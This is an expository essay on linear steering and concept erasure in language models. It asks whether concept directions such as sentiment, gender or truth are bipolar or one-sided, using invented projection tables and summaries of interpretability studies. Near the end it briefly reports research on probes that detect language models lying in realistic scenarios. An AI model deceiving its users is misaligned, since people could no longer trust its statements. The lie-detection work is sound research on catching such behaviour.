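# Bipolar and One-Sided Features in Linear Steering and Concept Erasure

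## What does the sign of a concept direction tell us?

Linear steering and concept erasure change what a neural network does without retraining it. For both, researchers first look for a direction in the network's internal state that seems to represent a concept, such as politeness, refusal or positive sentiment. Steering moves the state along that direction to get more or less of the concept in the output. Erasure changes the state so that a simple classifier can no longer detect the concept in it. Most of this work concerns large language models.

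Researchers usually choose a direction for the concept at its positive end, and the negative end may not mean anything. The negative end of a sentiment direction may well represent negative sentiment, but it is much less clear what the negative end of a "talks like a pirate" direction would represent.

### Activations and projections

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token position, each layer produces a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, which researchers call an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors sit in the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

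h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where the attention block brings in information from other positions and the MLP block transforms what is already at the position. Since the layers communicate by addition, a researcher can add one more vector by hand, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

An activation made up of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space. The projection of an activation x onto a direction d of length 1 is the dot product d·x, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The projection can be positive or negative. If d = (1, 0), for example, it is 3 for x = (3, 1) and −3 for x = (−3, 1). In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) interpret the projection as the degree to which the activation represents a concept, but warn that the neutral point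 need not be zero.

### Where directions come from

The simplest way to find a concept direction is the difference in means. A researcher averages the activations on examples with the concept, does the same for contrasting examples, and subtracts the second average from the first to get v = μ₊ − μ₋. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that when the examples come in pairs, no other fixed vector added to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners in average squared distance. The sign of v depends only on which average the researcher subtracts. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which has a language-model agent build such directions, therefore instructs the agent to state its convention, "positive class minus negative class", so that a reader can interpret the score.

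A linear probe is a classifier that learns weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b separates the two sets of examples. Its direction is w, and the sign of w again depends on which class we choose to label 1.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most, without using labels. It approximates the matrix of activations as H ≈ UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions. The sign is arbitrary in a stronger sense here, because multiplying one column of U and the matching column of V by −1 leaves the product unchanged, so nothing in the data favours d over −d. The direction itself may also be the wrong one. For some behaviours, Im and Li found that the first principal component was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates positive from negative examples.

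A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Nobody names the concepts in advance. Each learned unit, or latent, has an activation value and a decoder direction. In the standard design the value cannot be negative, so a two-ended concept needs two latents, as *AbsTopK* (2025) points out.

### Three things the two ends can mean

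A direction is bipolar if its ends carry opposite meanings, as with positive and negative sentiment. It is one-sided if one end means that a concept is present and the other end has no meaning of its own. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) gives pirate talk as an example. The last possibility is that the two ends have unrelated meanings, such as legal language and birds.

A network with fewer dimensions than concepts could benefit from putting two separate concepts on the same line, one in the positive half and the other in the negative half. This causes little interference if the two concepts seldom occur together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports five such "antipodal pairs" of features.

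The projections below are invented. Each column is a different direction.

| Sentence | Sentiment (bipolar) | Pirate talk (one-sided) | Law and birds (unrelated ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This film is wonderful. | +3.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| This film is awful. | −2.8 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| This film lasts two hours. | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Arr, hand over the map, matey. | −0.2 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| The tenant shall indemnify the landlord. | 0.0 | −0.1 | +2.9 |
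| A heron stood in the shallows. | +0.2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

Some sentence will always have the lowest score in a column. In the pirate column, two sentences tie for lowest, one about a film's length and one about a lease. They have nothing in common except that neither is spoken by a pirate, so a negative score in that column is noise.

The three film sentences come from *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to separate two ways of building a direction. Wonderful minus awful is a bipolar comparison, while wonderful minus two hours is a unipolar one, because it contrasts an evaluation with its absence. The terms describe the comparison rather than the thing compared. This distinction matters because subtracting any average from another gives a vector with two ends. Even pirate talk minus ordinary talk gives a vector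 that can be extended past ordinary talk, into a region with no examples.

A bipolar comparison also does not prove that the network stores the concept on a single axis. Suppose it stores praise on one direction, (1, 0), and blame on another, (0, 1). The difference in means is then (1, −1). Praise projects positively onto it, blame negatively and a neutral sentence at zero, as on a true sentiment axis. Only a mixed review, at (1, 1), reveals the two directions, because it also projects to zero even though it contains both praise and blame. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, build features both ways for similar reasons. For a concept with two classes, their pairwise construction yields one axis with a class at each end, while their one-sided construction learns a separate feature for the presence of each class.

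Papers use "unipolar" and "bipolar" differently. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* calls the ordinary positive-minus-negative vector "unipolar" because it pushes toward only one pole. It uses "bipolar" for the average of both poles minus a neutral average, a vector meant to bring out political content in general rather than the left or the right. Some directions also don't fit neatly into any of the three cases. When *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reversed the direction of a latent, its method's description changed from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan", which is neither the opposite nor unrelated.

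### Reading and writing

Two tests can show what each end of a concept direction means. In the reading test, we run many texts through the model, sort them by their projection onto the direction, and look at the texts at both extremes. In the writing test, we push the model's activations toward one end and observe what the model does.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which lets latents take negative values, classifies each latent by comparing its positive and negative peaks. A latent is bipolar if the two peaks are within a factor of three of each other, and positive-only or negative-only if one is at least ten times the other. By that rule, 12 of the top 64 latents at one attention site in Pythia-1B, a small open model, were bipolar. But the rule compares only the sizes of the peaks, so it would also count the law-and-birds direction as bipolar, and someone still has to read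 the sentences to tell what each side means.

The two tests can disagree. A probe may pick up information that later layers never use, which is why Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two tests in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They varied the direction continuously from a probe-like one to the plain difference in means, and compared how well each direction steered when all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. Near the probe end, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference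 for true answers only 21–64% as far as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

A direction that separates examples well may steer poorly because a classifier can give little weight to coordinates that later layers use. Suppose two class averages differ equally in two coordinates, but the second also varies widely with the topic of the text. A good classifier puts most of its weight on the first because the second is unreliable evidence, but the later layers may use both. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found support for a related explanation. Restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation substantially improved their steering, with little loss in detection. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with conflicting instructions. The direction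 that separated the examples best raised the measure of control only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of several probes raised it to 0.530.

These experiments compare whole directions, but the two tests can also disagree at just one end of a direction. Texts with opposite meanings might lie at the two extremes, while steering toward the negative one produces only garbled output. Or no natural text might lie far out on the negative side, while steering that way still changes the output in some consistent way. A researcher needs to run both tests at both ends to call a direction bipolar with any confidence. Even then, successful steering identifies what *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a "control handle", without showing that the model itself uses that direction as its variable for the concept.

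### Four operations

Researchers mostly use a concept direction to make one of four edits. In the formulas, d has length 1. The examples use x = (3, 1) and d = (1, 0), so the projection of x onto d is 3 before any edit.

| Operation | Formula | Result | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 2d | x + 2d | (5, 1) | 5 |
| Subtracting 2d | x − 2d | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Directional ablation | x − (d·x)d | (0, 1) | 0 |
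| Clamping to −2 | x − (d·x)d − 2d | (−2, 1) | −2 |

Adding and subtracting are the same operation with a positive or negative multiplier, and the added vector is called a steering vector. Directional ablation removes the whole component along d. Clamping, in the form shown, replaces that component with a chosen amount; a looser form changes the projection only when it falls outside a chosen range. The second coordinate stays at 1 in every row because the edits don't change anything perpendicular to d.

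Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each in proportion to its projection onto d. With two more activations, (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1), the three projections are 3, 0.5 and −1. Subtracting 2d lowers each by 2, to 1, −1.5 and −3, so the first activation still contains the concept, but more weakly, and the second crosses to the negative side. Ablation lowers the first projection by 3 and the second by 0.5, but raises the third by 1. Removing a direction therefore raises any negative projection, which matters only if negative projections represent something.

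Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured this difference across five models, using a fixed classifier that scored each edited activation for the pole its sentence expressed. Adding a bipolar difference in means raised the score of positive-pole examples by 0.2942 on average and lowered the score of opposite-pole examples by the same amount. Adding a unipolar difference at the same strength changed these scores by +0.0550 and −0.0550, respectively, so a direction built from presence and absence had much less effect on the contrast between the poles. Amplifying what each activation already contained along twenty directions fitted to both poles raised both scores, but only by about 0.03.

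### The same arithmetic in three cases

Im and Li state the usual expectation that if adding a vector moves the model toward a behaviour, subtracting it should have the opposite effect. This is reasonable for a bipolar direction. Subtracting 2d from the sentence about the film's length lowers its sentiment projection from 0.1 to −1.9, most of the way to "awful", so the model's output should become gloomy. The same subtraction on the pirate direction takes an ordinary sentence to about −2, where no sentence in the table lies. We can't predict the effect from the definition of a one-sided feature, and the output might not change or might degrade. Subtracting the law-and-birds direction should make the model start to talk about birds.

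The effect of ablation differs across the three directions in the same way. Ablating the sentiment direction removes the verdict from both the wonderful film and the awful one. Ablating the pirate direction changes little except the pirate sentence. Ablating the third direction to erase legal language also erases the heron, and clamping that direction to −2 would put birds into every sentence, including the lease. Even adding 2d to strengthen legal language moves the heron sentence from −3 to −1 and removes most of its bird content, a side effect that tests on contracts alone would not reveal.

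## What does the linear representation hypothesis say about negative amounts of a concept?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions and combine them by addition. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". This wording doesn't specify what, if anything, the opposite direction represents. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. These claims also differ on whether a concept can have a negative amount.

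### Concepts as ordered pairs of words

The oldest version of the hypothesis comes from word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that king − queen roughly equals man − woman. Adding the male-to-female vector to "king" therefore gives a point near "queen", and subtracting it from "queen" gives a point near "king". But Lee and colleagues note that GloVe word vectors gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

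Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned this pattern into a definition for language models. A model computes a vector λ(x) from the text so far, and it has a vector γ(y) for every token y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A concept is an ordered pair of values, such as male ⇒ female, with word pairs that differ only in that respect: (man, woman), (king, queen). It has a linear representation if there is a single vector v such that, for every pair,

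γ(second word) − γ(first word) = αv, with α > 0.

α can vary from pair to pair but can't be negative, because a negative α would reverse the pair's direction. The order of the words determines the sign, so if male ⇒ female has the vector v, female ⇒ male has the vector −v.

This definition makes every concept bipolar, because a concept needs a word at each end to enter the theory. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which equals α(λ·v). If α is 1, a projection of +2 gives "queen" 88% of the probability that the two words share, and −2 gives it 12%. A negative amount of "female" is therefore "male". A projection of zero means that the two words are equally likely, not that gender is absent. Even a text about rain has some projection onto v, which determines the odds between "queen" and "king" even though both are very unlikely to come next.

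The negative end of a concept depends on the pairs used to define it. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, including English ⇒ French, French ⇒ German and French ⇒ Spanish. French is the positive end of the first and the negative end of the other two, although neither German nor Spanish is the opposite of French in any ordinary sense.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the direction estimated from the other pairs much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was thing ⇒ part. The French ⇒ Spanish direction, estimated only from word pairs, also placed French Wikipedia passages on the negative side and Spanish ones on the positive side. That test included no third language, so it doesn't show where a text in neither language would fall. In a steering test on the prompt "Long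 live the", adding the male ⇒ female vector with a multiplier of 0.4 made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The theorem behind this test also covers negative multipliers, but the experiment used only positive ones.

These results have a narrow scope. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs apply only to the last layer, where the formula for P(y|x) holds, while most steering takes place in earlier layers. Many concepts also lack suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example.

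### Features without an opposite

"Is an animal" has no natural opposite either, because the things that are not animals are too varied to form a single concept. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes binary contrasts, such as mammal ⇒ bird, from binary features, such as animal or not. Adding the vector for a binary feature must make words with the attribute more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal, or of the values of concepts that can vary independently of being an animal.

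They proved that if a direction d of length 1 meets these conditions perfectly, then for a suitable choice of origin, every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has the same projection b > 0 onto d, and every other word has a projection of 0. The feature is then represented by a vector of length b. "Not an animal" has no vector of its own because it is the set of words with projection 0. In a trained model, they expect the projections to cluster closely around these two values.

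The choice of origin is arbitrary, however. Adding the same constant vector to every γ(y) multiplies all the terms exp(λ·γ(y)) by the same factor, so no probability changes. If we move the origin halfway toward the animals, they project to +b/2 and everything else to −b/2. The feature now looks bipolar, but the model's output is the same because it depends only on the gap b between the two groups.

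In this ideal case, adding c·d to λ multiplies the weight of each animal word by exp(cb) and leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose animal words have 20% of the probability. Addition with cb = 2 raises their share to 65%, and subtraction with cb = −2 lowers it to 3%. If they started with only 1%, the same subtraction would lower their share to 0.14%, a change hardly anyone would notice. The remaining words keep their relative proportions, so subtraction suppresses animals without promoting any particular alternative.

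A contrast is then the difference between two feature vectors. For example, mammal ⇒ bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. A direction with two meaningful ends can therefore consist of two one-sided features, as in the earlier example of praise and blame.

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They first whitened the γ vectors of Gemma-2B, a small open model, by centring and rescaling them so that they varied equally in all directions. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0 if the theory is right, the held-out nouns scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored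 about 0.

The result for the held-out members is more informative than the result for random words. Centring on the vocabulary average already brings the average projection of random words close to zero, so their position provides little evidence about how the model represents absence.

### Joy, sadness and nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same geometry appears where it should not. With the original code, words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories of random words, such as one beginning "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", formed the same kind of geometric figure as the animal categories. The animal categories also formed this figure in a random, untrained matrix of word vectors.

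The proposed explanation is that whitening makes word vectors closer to perpendicular, and random vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and we call a, b and c "bleggs" and the rest "rubes". The average of the three blegg vectors has a projection of 1/3 on every blegg and 0 on every rube, as the theorem requires, even though the category is meaningless.

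But the made-up category would fail the held-out test. If we estimate the blegg vector from a and b alone, c has a projection of zero onto it. The same thing happened with the shuffled WordNet categories, so the objection does not explain why held-out animal words have projections near 1.

In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the objection, one of the paper's authors replied that the plot of joy words had used no estimated vector for joy. Estimating one gave a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, where −1 would mean exact opposites and 0 a right angle. The revised paper added controls for its prediction that the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. When the researchers estimated each category from a separately drawn 70% of its words, the right angles remained for the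 real vectors and disappeared for shuffled ones.

The controls support the claims about hierarchy, but they don't show that joy is negative sadness. The theory's proponents see no problem with that, since some contexts should make both kinds of word more likely. The critics replied that they were still worried about steering, and they warn in their post that a geometry in which opposites look perpendicular makes "steering both ways impossible". That is an overstatement, because the theory predicts that steering along the joy vector minus the sadness vector works both ways. Subtracting the sadness vector alone should not produce joy, however, and with a cosine of 0.22 it might even reduce joy slightly.

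### Activations as sums of features

A third version describes the whole activation as a sum, x = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …, where hᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is the amount of that feature. Most amounts are zero for any one text. Sparse autoencoders are based on this version.

If a concept's amount can be negative, which end of each direction counts as positive is arbitrary, as it is for principal components. Yao and colleagues note that even a penalty on using many features does not determine which end is positive. If amounts cannot be negative, hᵢ and −hᵢ are separate features, and −hᵢ may represent something unrelated, as in some toy models.

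Any signed sum of feature directions can be rewritten without negative amounts. For example, −2 of "positive sentiment" becomes +2 of "negative sentiment", which has the opposite direction. The activation and the number of features used for any one text stay the same, although the dictionary may need up to twice as many directions. We therefore can't determine which version is right from how well the sum fits the activations. We have to find out whether later layers use the two opposite directions as one quantity.

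Signed amounts also make zero ambiguous. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as a function that is active on only some inputs and contributes nothing elsewhere. One of its examples assigns each whole-number token its value. The token "0" then adds nothing to the activation, and neither does a non-number token such as "heron". From this feature alone, a later layer could not distinguish a midpoint value of zero from the absence of any value.

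### Lines, rays, cones and circles

A concept's directions and the amounts it can take together form a shape in activation space. The last column of the table shows what happens when we reverse the sign of a point x in this shape.

| Shape | Points | Possible example | −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | all multiples of one direction | sentiment | the opposite value |
| Ray | zero and the positive multiples of one direction | pirate talk | outside the shape |
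| Cone | many rays from one starting point | days of the week, weakly or strongly present | outside the shape |
| Circle | fixed distance from a centre, in a plane | days of the week | half a turn away |

Park and colleagues use "cone" for the positive multiples of a single vector, which is a ray in this table. Their cone describes the differences between words rather than the amounts of a concept in an activation. For male ⇒ female, the differences all lie on one ray, while the projection of λ can take any value on a line.

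Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping similar decoder directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2-small, the groups included days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Changing activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models used the circles for calendar arithmetic that wraps around, such as finding the day four days after Saturday. The circle's radius varied with another direction, "intensity", so the researchers suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone.

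On a circle, a negative projection means that a point is more than a quarter turn from the chosen direction. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and we project them onto the direction of Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Among the days, a lower score means a day is farther from Monday around the week, and the point opposite Monday falls between Thursday and Friday. A word that isn't a day might sit at the centre and score 0, which is higher than Thursday's score. In the full cone, reversing the entire vector also reverses the intensity, and the result corresponds to no day.

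A network can arrange the months in a circle without doing calendar arithmetic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to record which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Its directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and so did the months in the raw word data, because their patterns of co-occurrence follow the calendar.

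Whether a circular feature refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends partly on how the hypothesis is defined. The circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and Engels and colleagues accept that it is linear in this sense. But it contradicts the narrower claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

### Reading, writing and adding up

Researchers often treat three claims as one: that a linear probe can read a concept from an activation, that adding a vector can write the concept into the activation with little effect on anything else, and that the activation is a sum of such concepts. The 2023 theory of Park and colleagues links the first two at the last layer, but in general the three claims are separate.

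Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, give each feature two vectors. The representation vector is what the feature adds to the activation, scaled by the feature's amount, and the probe vector is used to read that amount. Suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". The probe for "cat" must return 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second, so it is (1, −0.75). If a sad text without a cat has −1 of "happy", its activation is (−0.6, −0.8). Its projection onto the representation vector of "cat" is −0.6, but the probe correctly returns 0. The negative projection is interference from "happy", so it doesn't indicate a negative amount of "cat".

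They also proved that the third claim does not imply the first. Suppose there are m features in total and at most k are present at once. A nonlinear method can recover every amount from the sum using a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). A linear method with a small fixed error needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and on the order of k²·log m is enough. Doubling the number of features present therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear reading and roughly quadruples them for linear reading. The proof allows amounts from −1 to 1, but any bounded range gives the same rates, so banning negative amounts would not change this gap.

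Being able to read concepts with probes doesn't imply the third claim either. For example, a model could store several hundred cities in a hundred-dimensional subspace where each dimension is an attribute, such as latitude or population. Each city and each attribute would have its own direction, and probes could read both kinds at least approximately, because random directions in a hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When the text mentions Oslo, the activation would be the Oslo vector, which equals the sum of Oslo's attribute vectors. It would not be the Oslo vector plus those attribute vectors, which would be twice as long.

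The sign of the amounts depends on which list we choose. In a list of cities, each amount is 0 or 1, but in a list of attributes, an amount can be negative, as population might be for a city smaller than average. If some later parts of the network look up facts about Oslo and others compare latitudes, both lists describe something that the model uses. In that case, we can only ask whether amounts are negative for a particular list, not for the activation as a whole.

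Reading and writing a concept also involve different kinds of vector. Yao and colleagues explain that changing the coordinates of the activation space by an invertible matrix A turns a steering vector v into Av, but a probe w into A⁻ᵀw. The angle between v and w can therefore change, so it does not reliably show that they represent the same concept. Their dot product w·v stays the same, so if it is positive, adding v raises the probe's score in every coordinate system, though the model's behaviour may not change accordingly.

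### What would count against each version

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. A single counterexample can refute the strong hypothesis but not the weak one. The more specific versions are easier to test because each predicts something about sign.

| Version | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
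| Ordered word pairs | Some pairs for the same concept point the opposite way, or subtracting the vector does not favour the first word of each pair |
| One-sided feature with a length | Subtracting the vector consistently promotes one particular group of words that lack the attribute |
| Sum without negative amounts | Later layers use values on both sides of zero as a single graded quantity |
| Sum with signed amounts | Later layers treat the two halves of most directions as separate features |
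| Circle | Reversing a point within the plane does not give the value half a turn away |
| Linear reading | Texts with the concept lie at both extremes of every candidate direction, and texts without it lie between them |
| Linear writing | Adding the vector and subtracting it both strengthen the concept |

The joy words lie near zero on the sadness axis. This would count against the more specific claim that joy and sadness are opposite ends of a single line through zero, but by itself it doesn't contradict any of these versions of the hypothesis.

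## Which concepts have been found to run between two opposites?

Sentiment, truth and emotion are the best-studied candidates for bipolar directions. For each, researchers have found directions that separate the opposites and change what a model writes. A network that stores the two opposites as separate features could also produce both results, as in the earlier example of praise and blame. Gender is another candidate, since *AbsTopK* reports a single latent with "man" at one end and "woman" at the other.

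### Why the test needs neutral examples

To tell a single axis from two separate features, we need a third set of examples that express neither pole. If μ₊, μ₀ and μ₋ are the average activations on positive, neutral and negative examples, each pole gets its own vector:

p = μ₊ − μ₀ and n = μ₋ − μ₀.

The cosine between p and n, which is p·n divided by the product of their lengths, measures how nearly opposite the two poles are. The averages below are invented.

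| | One axis | Two one-sided features |
|---|---|---|
| Positive average | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Neutral average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Negative average | (−3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Positive minus negative | (6, 0) | (3, −3) |
| Cosine of p and n | −1 | 0 |

Most other tests give the same result in both columns. In the right-hand column, replacing a positive activation's projection with that of a negative one turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), the negative average. Steering can also work in both directions, since adding (3, −3) to a neutral activation supplies the full amount of the positive feature and subtracting it supplies the full amount of the negative one. Either operation also leaves the other feature at −3, which may have no effect.

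Subtracting p alone is more informative because it moves a neutral activation to (−3, 0), which is the average activation for negative text in the left-hand column but is far from all the examples in the right-hand column.

Real cases can fall between the two columns. We can write p = x + y and n = x − y, where y is half the difference between the poles and x is whatever both poles have that neutral text lacks, such as strong feeling. If x and y are perpendicular, the cosine is

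(|x|² − |y|²) / (|x|² + |y|²).

It is −0.6 if x is half as long as y, and 0 if they are equally long.

The neutral examples have to match the positive and negative ones in topic and style, because x also includes any accidental difference between the neutral texts and the others. For example, if the positive and negative texts are film reviews and the neutral ones are recipes, the neutral average in the left-hand column might move to (0, −3). Then p = (3, 3) and n = (−3, 3), and the cosine is 0 even though sentiment still has one axis. The average of the two poles can't replace neutral examples, because it makes x zero and the cosine −1 however the network represents the concept.

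### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They generated film reviews from a template and used five methods, including a difference in means, a linear probe and principal component analysis, to derive directions from the activations on the adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and about 0.02 or less with a random direction.

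For the reading test, the researchers projected words from ordinary web text onto the direction and asked GPT-4 to label a sample of them in context. Most words at one end were negative and most at the other were positive, with neutral words across a wide middle. In the most extreme 0.1% at each end, the direction classified words correctly 78–89% of the time, depending on how it had been derived. The researchers concluded that the tails represent a bipolar feature. However, the position of the neutral words doesn't favor this explanation over two separate features, because neutral words would lie in the middle in both cases.

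The direction also responds to context. In 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", the researchers compared the negated word's projection in the first and tenth layers. The projection switched sides in 78–100% of cases, so "fail" was at the positive end in the later layers.

To test whether changing the sentiment direction changes a model's output, the researchers replaced one prompt's projection onto the direction with that of a prompt of opposite sentiment. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, a direction trained for such swaps reversed every prediction on the template reviews and 53.5% of those on phrases from real reviews. The difference in means reversed 82% and 17%, respectively. In a larger Pythia model, ablating the trained direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Ablating random directions changed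 the results by less than 1%. The researchers also began a prompt with a glowing review and subtracted increasing multiples of the direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent.

These interventions show that the models use the direction, but they would also succeed in the case described in the right-hand column above. Tigges and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They had found a second direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative, and argued that the choice between one bipolar direction and two one-sided ones is "not well-defined", because x + y and x − y span the same plane as x and y. The algebra is correct, but the lengths of x and y can be measured with neutral text, and they influence the effect of subtracting only the positive vector.

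Later work has found much the same direction in newer models. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in eight styles, such as formal, casual and child-friendly. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the two versions' representations had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with a direction learned from other events, so sentiment has a stable shared direction. But that direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference for a single pair of texts, so a vector from one pair would mostly contain other things. Part of the rest depended on style, and steering along the tone components in Llama changed the tone while preserving the requested sentiment in 98.7% of outputs. The study compared only the two poles, so it does not show where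 neutral text lies.

In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) included neutral text. They used sentences from literature, Facebook posts and other sources that people had rated for sentiment, and counted a sentence as neutral if its rating was within one standard deviation of the average. They then compared the vectors from negative to neutral, from neutral to positive, and from negative to positive. The first vector is −n, the reverse of the vector from neutral to negative, so if sentiment lay on a single axis, the cosine between the first two would be +1 rather than −1.

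The negative-to-neutral, neutral-to-positive and full negative-to-positive vectors were all strongly similar, and the full vector was the most similar to the other two. This second result is expected because the full vector is the sum of the two halves and so lies between them. Even if the halves were perpendicular features of equal strength, the full vector would have a cosine of 0.71 with each. The strong similarity between the halves is therefore the evidence for something close to one axis. But the neutral sentences lay off the line between negative and positive, so the texts formed a curve, which the researchers take to mean that neutrality has content beyond the absence of sentiment.

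This is the most direct evidence that sentiment is bipolar, but it comes from one sentence-embedding model, which has 278 million parameters and turns whole sentences into vectors for comparison. The model doesn't generate text, so the study doesn't test sentiment in generated text.

### Truth and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how LLaMA-2 models represent simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". True and false statements separated clearly within each set of statements, but the direction from false to true sometimes differed between sets. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and their negations had opposite directions. In later layers the two directions were perpendicular, and later still they aligned. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in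 the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter model.

They suggest that the activations contain a second feature, such as how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". In the table, truth and association are each +1 or −1, and the model stores association three times as strongly as truth. The last column gives the projection onto the difference in means between the first two sentences.

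| Sentence | Truth | Association | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +3.2 |
| Paris is in Poland. | −1 | −1 | −3.2 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Paris is not in Poland. | +1 | −1 | −2.5 |

The direction looks like a perfect axis from false to true for the first two sentences, but it runs the other way for the last two. With truth as the first coordinate and association as the second, the difference in means is (2, 6) for the affirmative sentences and (2, −6) for the negated ones, and the cosine between them is −0.8. If the model stores both features equally strongly, the cosine is 0, and if it stores truth three times as strongly, the cosine is +0.8. A gradual change in the balance between the two features would explain the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers. It would also explain why adding the negated statements to the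 training data helped, since association cancels out across all four sentences and leaves a difference in means of (2, 0).

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a plane containing two truth-related directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B models. One, the general truth direction, separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. The other changes sign with negation, so it indicates whether a statement would be true without the "not". A classifier that accounted for both directions detected models' lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. The general truth direction carried over to new topics and types of statement, but Bürger and colleagues accept that it may be a combination of other features. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov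 and Martens, 2025) reports that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

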